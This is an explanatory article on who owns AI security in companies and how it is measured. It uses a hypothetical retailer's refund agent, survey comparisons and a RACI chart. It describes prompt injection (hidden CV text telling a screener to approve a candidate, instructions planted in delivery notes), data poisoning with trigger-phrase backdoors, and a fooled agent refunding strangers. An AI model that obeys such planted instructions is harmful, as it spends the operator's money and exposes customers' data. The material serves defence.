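# Ownership and performance metrics for AI security within organisations

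## What has to be secured in an AI system, and what does it mean to own that work?

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their connections from attack, theft and misuse, and limiting the damage when a system acts outside its permissions. Any organisation that builds or uses AI has to settle who does this work, who answers for it when it fails, and how to tell whether it is going well. Ownership usually refers to the first two questions, and performance metrics are the numbers used to answer the third. The same questions arise for a shop that rents a model for its chatbot and for the few companies that train the most capable models and have to guard them.

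An online retailer might put an AI agent on its customer service page to answer messages about late parcels, look up orders, change delivery addresses and pay refunds of up to $100. An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps and uses software tools with little or no approval of each step. The retailer's agent runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The retailer rents this model from an AI developer and sends each conversation to the developer's servers. The retailer's own staff supply most of the rest of the system.

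| Part | In the retailer's agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text the developer gathered, plus any old customer chats the retailer used to adapt the model | The developer; the retailer's data scientists |
| Reference data | Returns policy, product pages, order records | Merchandising and legal staff; customers, whenever they fill in an order form |
| Model | The rented language model | The developer |
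| Instructions | A standing text, the system prompt, that sets the agent's task and manner | The product team |
| Tools and permissions | Order lookup, address changes, refunds | Software engineers |
| Accounts | The agent's login to the order system; staff logins that can edit the agent | The IT or security team |
| Suppliers | The developer, the cloud host, makers of connecting software | Purchasing staff, and only through the contract |

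### What an attacker can reach

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes one method in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Publishers may distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, so an attacker can buy some of those domains and replace the contents. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular word or phrase. Researchers have found backdoors that persist after a customer adapts the model for its own use.

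The retailer's risk from poisoning is less clear. NIST says poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but it also says that poisoning a fairly small portion of a dataset may be enough. The real cases it lists, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and Gmail's spam filter, all involved systems that kept learning from new input after release. The retailer cannot inspect the developer's training data. It takes on a risk of its own if it adapts the model on old support chats, because they contain text written by customers.

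Someone can steal a model in two ways. An intruder can copy the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, or an outsider can send the model many queries and use the answers to work out its design or build an imitation. Research that NIST cites found that querying can't produce an exact copy, and that producing a functionally equivalent one would take a prohibitive amount of computation. The outsider is therefore left with partial information or a rough likeness.

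The retailer can mostly leave this to others, but it is one of the developer's highest priorities. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work by importance. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, and two kinds of hardware protection for weights and other sensitive components were also in the top ten.

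The retailer's larger worry is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the system to approve it for interview. Without breaking into any system, a customer of the retailer could type a similar instruction into a parcel's delivery notes, which the agent would read when it looked up the order.

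Security staff who come from web development tend to liken prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a command. NIST calls the underlying flaw similar, because in both cases data and instructions are sent together. David C agrees that the attacks are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A programmer can send a database the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine will then never execute the text. A language model cannot enforce that separation, because it receives everything as one run of text and predicts the next piece. Filters, training and markings around untrusted text make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be totally mitigated.

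If that is right, and nothing in NIST's account contradicts it, the design should assume that somebody has already fooled the agent. A fooled agent can do whatever harm an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. The $100 refund limit therefore protects the retailer more than any wording in the system prompt, if ordinary code outside the model enforces it. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While the agent reads one customer's messages, it should be able to open only that customer's orders.

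The experts in Gekker and colleagues' paper ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, so the ranking deserves some caution. The way prompt injection works also shows that these frameworks are important, independently of the ranking.

Permissions attach to accounts. If the agent's login can read every order in the system, so can anyone who steers the agent. Staff accounts also need securing, because anyone who takes over a product manager's login can rewrite the agent's instructions. According to The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months*, in October 2026 hackers used an infected work computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two engineers at the cryptocurrency exchange. They then used one engineer's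 permission to deploy software to begin a $6.3 billion theft. Binance's statement, quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), lists "compromised internal AI tooling" alongside fake job interviews and malicious downloads. The company has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls.

The retailer is also exposed through shadow AI, which is the use of AI tools in an organisation without its approval or knowledge. For example, a support worker who pastes a customer's complaint and address into a free chatbot has sent personal data to a supplier the retailer hasn't vetted.

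### Why the parts fall to different teams

No single team or company can change everything in the table. NIST observes that with generative AI, different organisations often carry out data collection, training, deployment and application building. The retailer can ask the developer how it guards its training data, but cannot check for itself.

Teams inside the company also want different things. In TechTarget's *From security to trust*, Aaron Weismann, chief information security officer (CISO) at the health system Main Line Health, says his main concerns are poisoning and data leaving the organisation. He says his legal and compliance colleagues focus on regulation and permissions, the data scientists on the model's accuracy, and the product staff on adoption and efficiency. He is describing only one employer, but the same conflict could easily arise at the retailer. The product team wants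 the agent to settle refunds without a human, because that is the point of having it, but every limit the security team asks for sends some customers back to the queue for a human.

Another difficulty is that the agent's behaviour can change when nobody has changed any code. Ordinary software changes when engineers release a new version, and the security review is tied to that release. The retailer's agent can also change when the developer updates the model behind the same connection, or when a merchandiser rewrites the returns page that the agent consults. Even when none of this changes, a language model can give different answers to the same question, which TechTarget cites as one reason older controls suit these systems poorly.

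Suppose the retailer tests its agent in March and the agent ignores the planted delivery note. In May the developer ships an update that makes the model better at following instructions, including planted ones. The March result no longer describes the system, but the retailer's change log doesn't record the update. Someone has to own the job of learning about the update and rerunning the test, and none of the teams in the table does by default.

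### Security and governance

AI governance is the wider set of decisions about which AI uses an organisation allows, on what conditions and under whose authority. For the retailer, these include whether to let a machine refuse a refund at all and whether to tell customers that they are talking to one. Security covers questions such as whether a stranger can make the agent refund somebody else's order. The refund limit belongs to both, since it reflects how far the company trusts the agent and caps what an attacker can take.

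NIST's documents follow roughly this line. Its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft that applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It lists models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data as components to secure, and excludes considerations beyond cybersecurity. NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework covers responsible use more broadly. The draft profile also covers using AI for defence and defending against attackers who use AI, both of which people often call AI security as well. NIST took comments until January 2026 and has not issued a final version. It now calls the project the *Cyber SI Profile*, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence".

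The word "governance" can be confusing here, because security frameworks have a governance part of their own. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists what the draft puts under "Govern", including policy, oversight, supply chain risk, and roles, responsibilities and authorities. These items concern governance of the security programme, so a company can have all of them in order without ever having decided whether the agent should exist.

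### Accountable and responsible

In security management, "responsible" and "accountable" name different positions, though the words are near synonyms in everyday speech. A responsible team carries out a task, while an accountable owner is the one named person who answers for the outcome, whoever did the work. Suppose the retailer's engineers build the refund limit and it fails. They were responsible for building it, but if the head of customer service is the accountable owner, she explains to the board why the money went to strangers, even though she never worked on the code.

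Many organisations write the division down in a RACI chart, a table with a row for each task and a column for each person or team. Letters in the cells show who is responsible, who is accountable, who must be consulted and who need only be informed. The usual convention is that a task can have several responsible parties but only one accountable party, because two people who answer for the same outcome can each blame the other.

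A chart like this is incomplete unless it also assigns decision rights, meaning the authority to take particular decisions. One such decision is whether to stop the agent on a Friday evening, when the queue is long and a shutdown will lose sales. If the CISO is accountable for a breach but only the head of product can switch the agent off, being accountable only means taking the blame afterwards.

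The authority to accept risk matters more for AI agents than for most software. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to live with a known risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. David C writes that security teams and risk owners must treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will remove, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A company that lets an agent read text from strangers has therefore in effect accepted that risk, but unless someone has signed for it, nobody owns the decision.

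US federal agencies have a formal position for the person who accepts a system's risk. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* defines this person as an official with authority to assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. In this model the CISO has a separate, advisory role, which under NIST's entry *chief information security officer* includes serving as the main link to authorising officials and system owners.

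Companies define ownership less neatly. Weismann told TechTarget that he and his team own "the risk to information". Pritesh Parekh, who holds the same post at the software company PagerDuty, said in the same article that his role had grown to include governing and assuring AI use across the company. If a board hired one of them expecting the other's idea of the job, either no one would be responsible for the customer service agent or there would be a dispute over who was.

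### What the numbers are for

A performance metric can be used to steer a team's work, compare this quarter with the last, or hold someone to account, but one number rarely does all three well. To steer their work, the retailer's engineers want to know which attacks got through this week, and they will replace attacks that stop working with harder ones. This makes results hard to compare over time, because the test has changed. Holding a manager to account by tying their bonus to the share of attacks the agent resists gives them a reason to prefer easy attacks.

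Three metrics come up most often in this field. Coverage is the share of AI systems, or of some other defined set, to which a control, test or monitor applies. Detection time is the time from the start of an incident until someone recognises it as one. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in a defined test that achieve the attacker's goal.

Each metric depends on a definition that somebody has to set beforehand, and the retailer's case shows how awkward that can be. The support worker's free chatbot is missing from any count of the company's AI systems, so it cannot lower the coverage figure. If the agent is polite and stays under the refund limit, a refund to the wrong person looks like good service in the logs.

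## Who is in charge of AI security in organisations today?

At most companies, the existing security team appears to protect AI systems, while a different executive, or nobody in particular, is accountable for the company's use of AI as a whole. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict each other about who runs AI security, mostly because their questions differ. In one, 84% of CISOs manage it, while in another the CISO ranks fourth among the people who lead it, with 14.5%.

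### Which executive answers for AI

The most detailed recent figures come from the *2026 Security Organizational Design Report*, published on October 20, 2026 by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, which recruits security leaders. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that more than 1,400 CISOs and security staff took part, but only 514 participants, all CISOs, answered the questions about AI. They said which executive is primarily accountable for AI governance at their company and whether the company has a head of AI security.

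| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable for AI governance | Chief information officer (CIO) accountable | Dedicated head of AI security | Head of AI security who also has another job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | 6% | 38% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | 9% | – |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | 18% | 47% |

The CISO's share falls from 26% to 11% once revenue passes $1 billion, a drop that chance alone would almost never produce if the CISOs were a random sample. The further drop to 7% may be due to chance, because 7% of 73 CISOs is about five people. The most common answer at the largest companies was a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22%, but only about three more people gave that answer than named the CIO.

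Small companies probably give the job to the CISO more often because they have fewer executives to choose from. The 26% is probably also too high for small companies in general, since only companies with a CISO could answer and many small ones don't have one.

Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs in each tier said that no single executive is accountable for AI governance (Infosecurity Magazine puts the lower end at 14%). Hinton, who writes for the insurance trade, concludes that at up to one in five companies, nobody is accountable for the controls behind an AI-related claim. The survey doesn't show this, because a company where no executive is accountable for AI governance may still have a CISO who is accountable for its security controls.

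Excluding these companies and those that named a CISO, a CIO or, in the top tier, a chief AI officer leaves a third or slightly more of the companies in every tier. In those, the accountable person presumably holds some other post. BSI, the British standards body, describes similar variation, with some firms appointing chief AI officers, others widening the job of an existing technology or data executive, and others relying on councils drawn from several departments. BSI thinks no single best approach has emerged yet.

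In February, IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) had presented CISOs as emerging leaders of AI governance across their organisations. The October figures don't support that if leading means being accountable. They are consistent with CISOs leading in a weaker sense, by drafting the AI policy and running the reviews while the CIO is accountable for the result.

### The head of AI security

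These figures include two new jobs with confusingly similar names. A chief AI officer or head of AI oversees how a company uses AI, while a head of AI security is a security leader responsible for the risks that come with it.

In the report, 65% of companies with revenue of $10 billion or more have a head of AI security, as do 44% of companies in the smallest tier. These figures include both dedicated heads (18% of the largest companies and 6% of the smallest) and people who combine the job with another leadership role (47% and 38%). Infosecurity Magazine compares the 65%, the report's best-known number, with 9% of companies in the middle tier and 6% in the smallest, which makes the role look confined to very large companies. The comparison is wrong for at least the smallest tier, because the 6% counts only dedicated heads. The 9% probably does too, since it falls between 6% and 18%, but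 neither article confirms this.

A difference by company size remains after the correction. Dedicated heads of AI security are about three times as common at the largest companies as at the smallest, and the 21-point gap in having anyone in charge of it is too large to be due to chance.

The published percentages show how many companies have assigned the combined role, but not how much time, staff or authority comes with it. At the online retailer with the customer service agent, the role might go to a security architect who reviews all new software and gains a second title when the agent goes live. If nobody takes any work away from her, the company has a head of AI security but no more hours for securing AI than it had before.

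IANS and Artico call the role one of the fastest-emerging in this year's data. Nick Kakolowski, IANS's senior research director, told Hinton that respondents mentioned it more often than any other new role, including in write-in answers. This is good evidence that security leaders are thinking about the role, but it does not measure growth, because IANS asked its AI questions for the first time this year.

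BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports that 10% of companies had a dedicated AI security team in July 2025. That figure is not directly comparable with the 65% from 15 months later, which counts titles rather than teams and covers only the largest companies. The 2026 figures for dedicated heads, which range from 6% to 18%, are a fairer match, and they are consistent with hardly any change.

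Artico also has a stake in the subject, since companies pay it to find security executives. Steve Martano, a partner there, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI is creating a premium for leaders who can bridge technical security, risk and compliance. But he also advised companies to consider whether they can develop the expertise internally before recruiting externally.

BetaNews reported that in most organisations, responsibility for AI security fell to existing IT or security teams. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, describes a survey of over 300 security professionals that he ran with Sounil Yu. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by security features from AI and cloud providers, then controls built in-house, and finally products made specifically for AI security.

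### Why other surveys give different answers

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, govern and secure IT, asked a much wider group a similar question in its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. More than 3,400 people in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology answered. According to ISACA, 28% placed ultimate responsibility for AI with the board or executives, 18% with the CIO or chief technology officer and 13% with the CISO, while 20% did not know.

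Ultimate responsibility for an AI system could mean taking the blame for harm or managing the system, and a board could easily do the first without ever having done the second. ISACA introduces its findings as partly about accountability for harm from AI systems, and writes of who "would be responsible", which suggests that respondents were thinking about who would take the blame. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* presents the same percentages as answers about who manages AI applications.

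A 2025 report by Acuvity, a company that sells AI security software, ranks CISOs fourth among those who lead AI security. *A Lack of AI Governance Leads to Additional Security Risks* (Sutherland, 2025) lists who leads it in the companies surveyed: CIOs at 29%, chief data officers at 17%, infrastructure teams at 15% and CISOs at 14.5%. Sutherland calls this a departure from other areas of security, where the CISO usually has primary responsibility. Her article gives no sample size, and only 2.5 points separate second place from fourth, so the CISO's exact rank means little, though the CIO's lead is much clearer.

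Two other vendors asked CISOs about their own jobs and got very different results. HackerOne, which organises outside hackers to test companies' systems, surveyed more than 400 CISOs in 13 industries. TechTarget reports that 84% of them manage AI security and a third test their AI by attacking it to find weaknesses, so at least about half of those surveyed manage AI security without running such tests. The 2026 CISO report from Splunk, which sells security monitoring software, has an even higher figure. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* reports that nearly all of the CISOs in Splunk's survey said they are responsible for AI governance and risk management.

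| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | CISO's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search, October 2026 | 514 CISOs | Which executive has primary accountability for AI governance | 7% to 26%, depending on revenue | Hinton |
| ISACA, March 2026 | Over 3,400 audit, governance, security, privacy and technology staff | Who has ultimate responsibility for AI | 13% | ISACA |
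| Acuvity, 2025 | Number not given | Who leads AI security | 14.5% | Sutherland |
| HackerOne | Over 400 CISOs | Whether they manage AI security | 84% | TechTarget |
| Splunk, 2026 | CISOs, number not given | Whether AI governance and risk management fall to them | Nearly all | Help Net Security |

All five results could describe the same company. Suppose the retailer's security team checked the customer service agent before launch and now watches its logs. The CIO chairs the committee that approves new uses of AI, and the CISO sits on it. The CISO can truthfully tell HackerOne that she manages AI security, and tell Splunk that AI governance falls under her responsibility. When IANS asks her which executive is primarily accountable for governance, she names the CIO. A privacy officer answering ISACA's poll imagines a scandal over leaked addresses and picks the board. A network engineer surveyed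 by Acuvity might name the CIO as the leader of AI security, because the CIO signed the contract with the AI developer.

IANS found that a small minority of CISOs were in charge of AI governance, and Splunk found that nearly all were. The gap comes mostly from the form of the question, since both surveys covered the same topic and the same type of respondent. IANS asked for a single accountable executive, while Splunk's CISOs could count anything in which they had a share. Headlines that say CISOs "own" AI therefore blur the difference between being accountable and being responsible.

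A respondent's position probably also affects their answer about who owns AI security, though the best evidence comes from a question about control. Heimdal (2026), a cybersecurity company, asked 1,000 IT professionals in the UK and the US whether their organisation had AI risk under control. In the US, 29% of executives said yes, compared with 7% of the mid-level practitioners who manage the risk day to day. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%. Heimdal's announcement does not show that the two groups worked for the same employers, although it describes the gap as a divide inside the same organisations. If rank affects answers about control this much, it could well affect answers about ownership, and CISOs have an obvious reason to overstate their own role.

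Some CISOs may also have been thinking of the use of AI for defence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), a survey report commissioned by Google, covers this as well as the protection of AI systems. A CISO who has bought an AI tool to sort her team's alerts might say she manages AI security even if she has never looked at the retailer's customer service agent.

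### What remains after a fair comparison

Three of the surveys appear to have asked respondents to name a single owner, and their results are much closer than the headlines suggest. When IANS's three tiers are pooled, about 18% of its respondents named the CISO, compared with 13% of ISACA's and 14.5% of Acuvity's. For the CIO, the figures are about 26%, 18% and 29%. Some of this agreement may be luck. The pooled figure depends on how many small companies IANS happened to reach, ISACA counts the CIO and the chief technology officer together, and the three surveys asked about slightly different things. Even so, the surveys came from organisations with different interests and drew on different respondents, and in all three, less than a fifth of respondents overall named the CISO.

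The CIO is ahead of the CISO in all three. The CISO leads only in small companies (26% against 20%), but that gap is about 15 people and could be due to chance. In a company with revenue above $1 billion, it is reasonable to guess that someone other than the CISO is responsible for AI governance.

It is less clear who leads the narrower work of AI security. IANS (2026) and Artico surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May. Of those who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 81% said they owned the AI security budget, compared with 50% of the pessimists. In the October survey, fewer than a fifth of CISOs held primary accountability for AI governance. Because the same two firms ran both surveys and CISOs answered both, the comparison is the clearest evidence available that companies treat security and governance as separate jobs.

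Acuvity's figure suggests the opposite, because Acuvity asked about security and still only 14.5% named the CISO. Owning a budget is not quite the same as leading the work, and the survey was a year older, but neither difference seems enough to explain such a wide gap. Acuvity may have reached people outside the security team who see less of what the CISO does, or CISOs may overstate their role. Finding out would require asking the CISO, the CIO and an engineer at the same company the same question, which was not done in any of these surveys. Until then, HackerOne's 84% is better read as the share of CISOs with some role in AI security than as the share in charge of it.

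Two of the figures for missing owners are similar but measure different problems, so neither confirms the other. In ISACA's poll, 20% did not know who was responsible, while in IANS's survey, 15% to 19% said that no single executive was accountable. An employee may not know about an owner who exists, or may name the CISO at a company where nobody has agreed to that. Not knowing is a problem even when there is an accountable owner, because a support worker at the retailer who sees the agent refunding strangers on a Friday evening needs to know whom to call.

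The most common answer in ISACA's poll, the board or executives, is also the vaguest. Some of the 28% who chose it may have meant the CIO, who is also an executive. In the IANS and Artico report, only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others had fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, and 43% to 48% had no plans for one. A board without such a committee can still oversee AI, for example through its audit or risk committee.

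### The claim that 73% of companies are in conflict

In a survey of 250 IT and security leaders by HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells software for protecting AI models, 73% reported "internal conflict over ownership of AI security controls". Articles and presentations often repeat this figure as the share of organisations with such conflict. HiddenLayer published it on March 18, 2026, in the announcement of its annual threat report, which does not give the wording of the question. The web page for the report, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), credits the research to more than 500 security professionals and does not explain the difference from 250.

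The previous edition of the survey suggests a milder reading. It also covered 250 IT leaders, of whom 76% reported "ongoing internal debate about which teams should control AI security" (HiddenLayer, 2024). (The announcement's date must be a slip for 2025, since the text counts breaches over the whole of 2024.) If HiddenLayer asked much the same question both times, its wording changed from "debate" to "conflict" while the share fell by only three points, which is well within chance for samples of this size.

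The earlier wording is also about who should control AI security, while most of the other surveys were about who does. People can disagree about how to divide the work even when it is clear who is accountable. If only 15% to 19% of companies lack a single executive for AI governance, and HiddenLayer's respondents work at broadly similar companies, then most of the 73% who reported disagreement must work at companies that have one.

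That would not be surprising. The retailer can quickly decide that the CIO is responsible for AI governance and the CISO for AI security. It would still have to decide whether the product team or the security team maintains the filter on customers' messages, who reruns the attack tests when the developer updates the model, and which team pays for this work.

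## How can the work be divided between security, engineering and product teams?

A company can give the daily work of AI security to a central team, place security staff inside its product teams, or have a central team write rules that the product teams carry out.

These options overlap with the models in *From Sedimentary To Strategic*, a summary by the research firm Forrester of its guide for CISOs. Forrester distinguishes centralised, federated, business-centric, product-centric and oversight-centre security organisations. It says most companies run a hybrid and that their leaders rarely state what they want from it. The summary doesn't give company examples or compare breach rates, so the case for each arrangement rests on argument rather than data.

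### Three ways to organise it

A central AI security team lets every product draw on the same specialists, since few staff are likely to know both how to attack a language model and how the retailer's order system works. A central team also shields testers from pressure to meet the launch date, because testers who report to the CISO lose nothing if the agent ships a week late. Forrester recommends centralised security for highly regulated industries whose business units need tight coordination.

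The main drawback of the centralised model is delay. The product team can rewrite the agent's system prompt in an afternoon, but a security team that serves the whole company may not look at the new text for weeks. Product staff then either wait or stop asking for reviews. Forrester expects the centralised model to fail badly at companies that began as digital businesses, such as online retailers, and thinks they probably need a product-centric one.

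For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in their core business. Ten described departments working in isolation and gaps in communication, and ten wanted clearer responsibilities. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and asked about trustworthy AI in general, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are.

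Security staff inside a product team hear about a change as soon as somebody proposes it, while it is still easy to alter. For example, if the product manager wants an AI agent to read photos of damaged parcels, the team's security engineer can point out that a photo may contain hidden instructions.

Embedding security engineers in product teams takes a lot of people. If the retailer has twelve product teams and five people in security, embedding all five would cover fewer than half of the teams and leave nobody to watch the network. An embedded engineer may also come to share the priorities of the manager whose launch she is supposed to question, although it helps if she still formally reports to the CISO. Embedded engineers also won't find the support worker's free chatbot, because it isn't part of any product.

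The retailer's five-person security team can reach all twelve product teams by setting central rules. It might rule that ordinary code must enforce every spending limit, that an agent may open only the records of the customer it is talking to, and that no team may move to a new model version until the attack tests have passed. Each product team then works out how to comply.

Teams can appear to follow rules of this kind without doing what they require. A product team that is behind schedule can report that it has tested the agent after trying only three attacks from a blog post, and the central team will not find out unless it checks. Teams may also lack the skill to do what a rule requires.

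For a company of the retailer's size, the best starting point seems to be central rules that the product team carries out, except for work it has a reason to do badly or cannot do at all. The security team should run the attack tests itself, because a product team gains from an easy test. It should also watch the logs, because an attacker who fools one agent may go on to try the others.

### A chart for the customer service agent

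The RACI chart below applies this mix to the agent. An A means the head of that team (the head of product, the head of engineering, the CISO or the general counsel) is the accountable owner. R, C and I mark the teams that are responsible, consulted and informed. Adversarial testing means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses.

| Task | Product | Engineering | Security | Customer service | Legal |
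|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | R | R | A/R | C | I |
| Threat analysis | C | R | A/R | C | I |
| Permissions | C | A/R | C | I | – |
| Changes to instructions and tools | A/R | R | C | I | C |
| Model updates | C | A/R | R | I | – |
| Adversarial testing | I | C | A/R | – | – |
| Log monitoring | I | C | A/R | R | – |
| Authority to stop the agent | I | I | A/R | R | I |
| Reporting incidents outside the company | I | C | R | C | A/R |
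| Risk acceptance | A/R | C | C | C | C |

Risk acceptance is probably the assignment that people would dispute most. The head of product is better placed to sign than the CISO, because the head of product benefits from the agent and can redesign or withdraw it. Many would expect the CISO to sign, since she understands the risk best, but a CISO who signs for other people's products collects risks that she can't reduce. The US federal model, with its authorising officials, makes the same split.

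The head of product might sign anything that gets the agent launched. To reduce this risk, the retailer can attach the CISO's written opinion to every acceptance and have each acceptance expire after a year or at the next model update. It can also send large risks to the chief executive, which requires estimating their size. The $100 limit applies to each refund, so if the agent can handle 3,000 refund conversations a day and an attacker finds wording that always works, the retailer could lose $300,000 a day. The head of product should have to sign off on that possible loss or have the engineers add a daily limit.

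The same arithmetic explains why the security staff on duty and the customer service shift manager can both stop the agent without asking the head of product. An unnecessary stop on a Friday evening loses some sales and causes a long queue, but a fooled agent can pay out $750,000 if everyone waits for permission from 6 p.m. on Friday until 6 a.m. on Monday. The head of product should decide when to restart the agent, after hearing from the CISO, because there is no hurry once it has stopped. Engineers have to build and test the switch beforehand, but nobody should need an engineer to use it.

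A shift manager who dislikes the agent could abuse the power to stop it. I would be surprised if this delayed the retailer's response to more than one real attack, but the risk is a good reason to record every stop and why it was made.

Engineering is accountable for agents' permissions because engineers write the code that enforces them. Making the CISO accountable would mean holding her responsible for limits she cannot inspect without help. She influences permissions through the central rules, which cap what any agent may do. A team that wants to exceed that cap has to go through risk acceptance.

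Nobody was responsible for handling model updates when the developer's update in May made the retailer's March test obsolete. The head of engineering gets this job because her team manages the connection to the developer and is the first to see a notice or a new version number. Security reruns the attacks on the new version, and engineering keeps the old version until the new one passes, provided the developer still offers the old one.

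Customer service has an R (responsible) for log monitoring, which is unusual. A refund to the wrong person can look normal in the logs, but a support worker may read the real customer's complaint the next day. The retailer should therefore have support staff check a sample of refunds and report odd ones to security.

The general counsel is accountable for reporting incidents outside the company because legal deadlines apply and because the incident may be a failure of the CISO's own controls. The security team should write the factual account, since lawyers have their own reasons to say little. The CIO, who approves most software purchases, could equally own the inventory. The CISO owns it here because her team can see unapproved tools in the network traffic.

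A chart may also be the wrong remedy. Cooper (2026), an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argues in *Data Security Has an Architecture Problem, Not a Governance Problem* that companies mistake their problems with AI accountability for disputes over decision rights between security, data and privacy leaders. Cooper mainly blames the fragmentation of security architecture over the past decade. This is plausible for permissions. If the retailer keeps order records in four systems with four sets of access rules, the head of engineering has no single place to limit what the agent can read, even if the chart assigns them that job. The argument is less convincing for stopping the agent or accepting a risk, because somebody has to make those decisions even if the systems are well integrated.

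### What the standards assign to whom

Most published standards tell a company to name an owner but leave the choice to the company. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the broadest. Its governance items include clearly defined roles and an inventory of AI systems, resourced according to the organisation's risk priorities. NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which are unrelated to ownership.

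NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisations make a human responsible for an AI system's actions and decide who is accountable for what autonomous systems do. It also recommends giving the staff who manage AI systems enough authority and budget. A company that gives its security architecture lead a second title but no extra hours would not meet these recommendations.

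The draft gives the decision about accountability for autonomous systems a priority of 3, the lowest of its three levels. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), level 3 means "foundational" and does not equate to low priority, so the rating does not mean the decision can wait. After more than 1,400 comments on the draft, NIST now prefers to drop the levels, because priorities differ between industries and would soon go out of date.

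ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how organisations manage AI. In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026), an independent researcher, says the standard emphasises policy, objectives and continual improvement. According to Iyer, neither this standard nor NIST's framework specifies how an engineering team assigns ownership, organises its on-call staff or decides to undo a change. Three of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed thought that ISO standards were no longer sufficient and wanted real-time technical assessment of AI systems.

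The most specific duties come from *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, also known as EN 304 223. It contains 13 principles covering design to disposal, and for nearly all of them it names the kinds of organisation mainly responsible. National standards bodies in Europe had until September 30, 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard builds on the UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security, and Wired-Gov reported after the standard's release that the UK would soon update the code to match.

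### What the supplier owes the customer

ETSI's standard also works as a shared-responsibility model, a published division of security duties between a supplier and its customer. It separates developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from system operators, who deploy and maintain one. In the table, "must" marks ETSI's requirements and "should" marks its recommendations.

| Matter | The model's developer | The retailer as system operator |
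|---|---|---|
| Testing | Must test before release; should share the findings | Must test before deployment and rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use |
| Threats the developer cannot fix | Must tell operators | Must tell the agent's users |
| Updates | Must provide security updates where possible and notify operators; should help them evaluate other changes | Must pass on security updates and tell users before it updates a model |
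| Access | Must guard its connection against attack, for example by limiting the rate of queries | Must give the agent only the permissions it needs |
| Logs | Should log changes to system prompts and settings | Must log system and user actions; should look for anomalies |
| Incidents | Must maintain and test a response plan | Must maintain and test a response plan |

The retailer probably belongs in both columns. Its engineers connected the rented model to the refund tool and its product team wrote the instructions, so it has created an AI system even though it did not create the model. It should therefore keep its own log of changes to the system prompt. ETSI also defines data custodians, who control the permissions and integrity of the data a system uses, and the retailer is one of these for its order records. The standard does not divide these duties among the retailer's departments,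 so the retailer still needs a chart to do that.

As the row on updates shows, the developer must notify operators of security updates, but this doesn't cover changes like the one in May, which simply made the agent's model better at following instructions. For those, ETSI only recommends that developers support their customers, for example with early access or fixed versions. The retailer's contract should therefore require advance notice of every model change and the right to stay on the old version while the retailer tests the new one. A small customer may not get either term, but its engineers can rerun a short set of tests every night and look for differences in the results.

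ETSI also requires companies to investigate an outside provider before relying on it. This may be hard to do well, because ten of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. Three said the AI provider or product developer is seen as accountable for the system.

A customer who loses money is unlikely to accept that view. Iyer cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. The retailer may recover some of its losses from the developer under their contract, but its customers will come to the retailer first.

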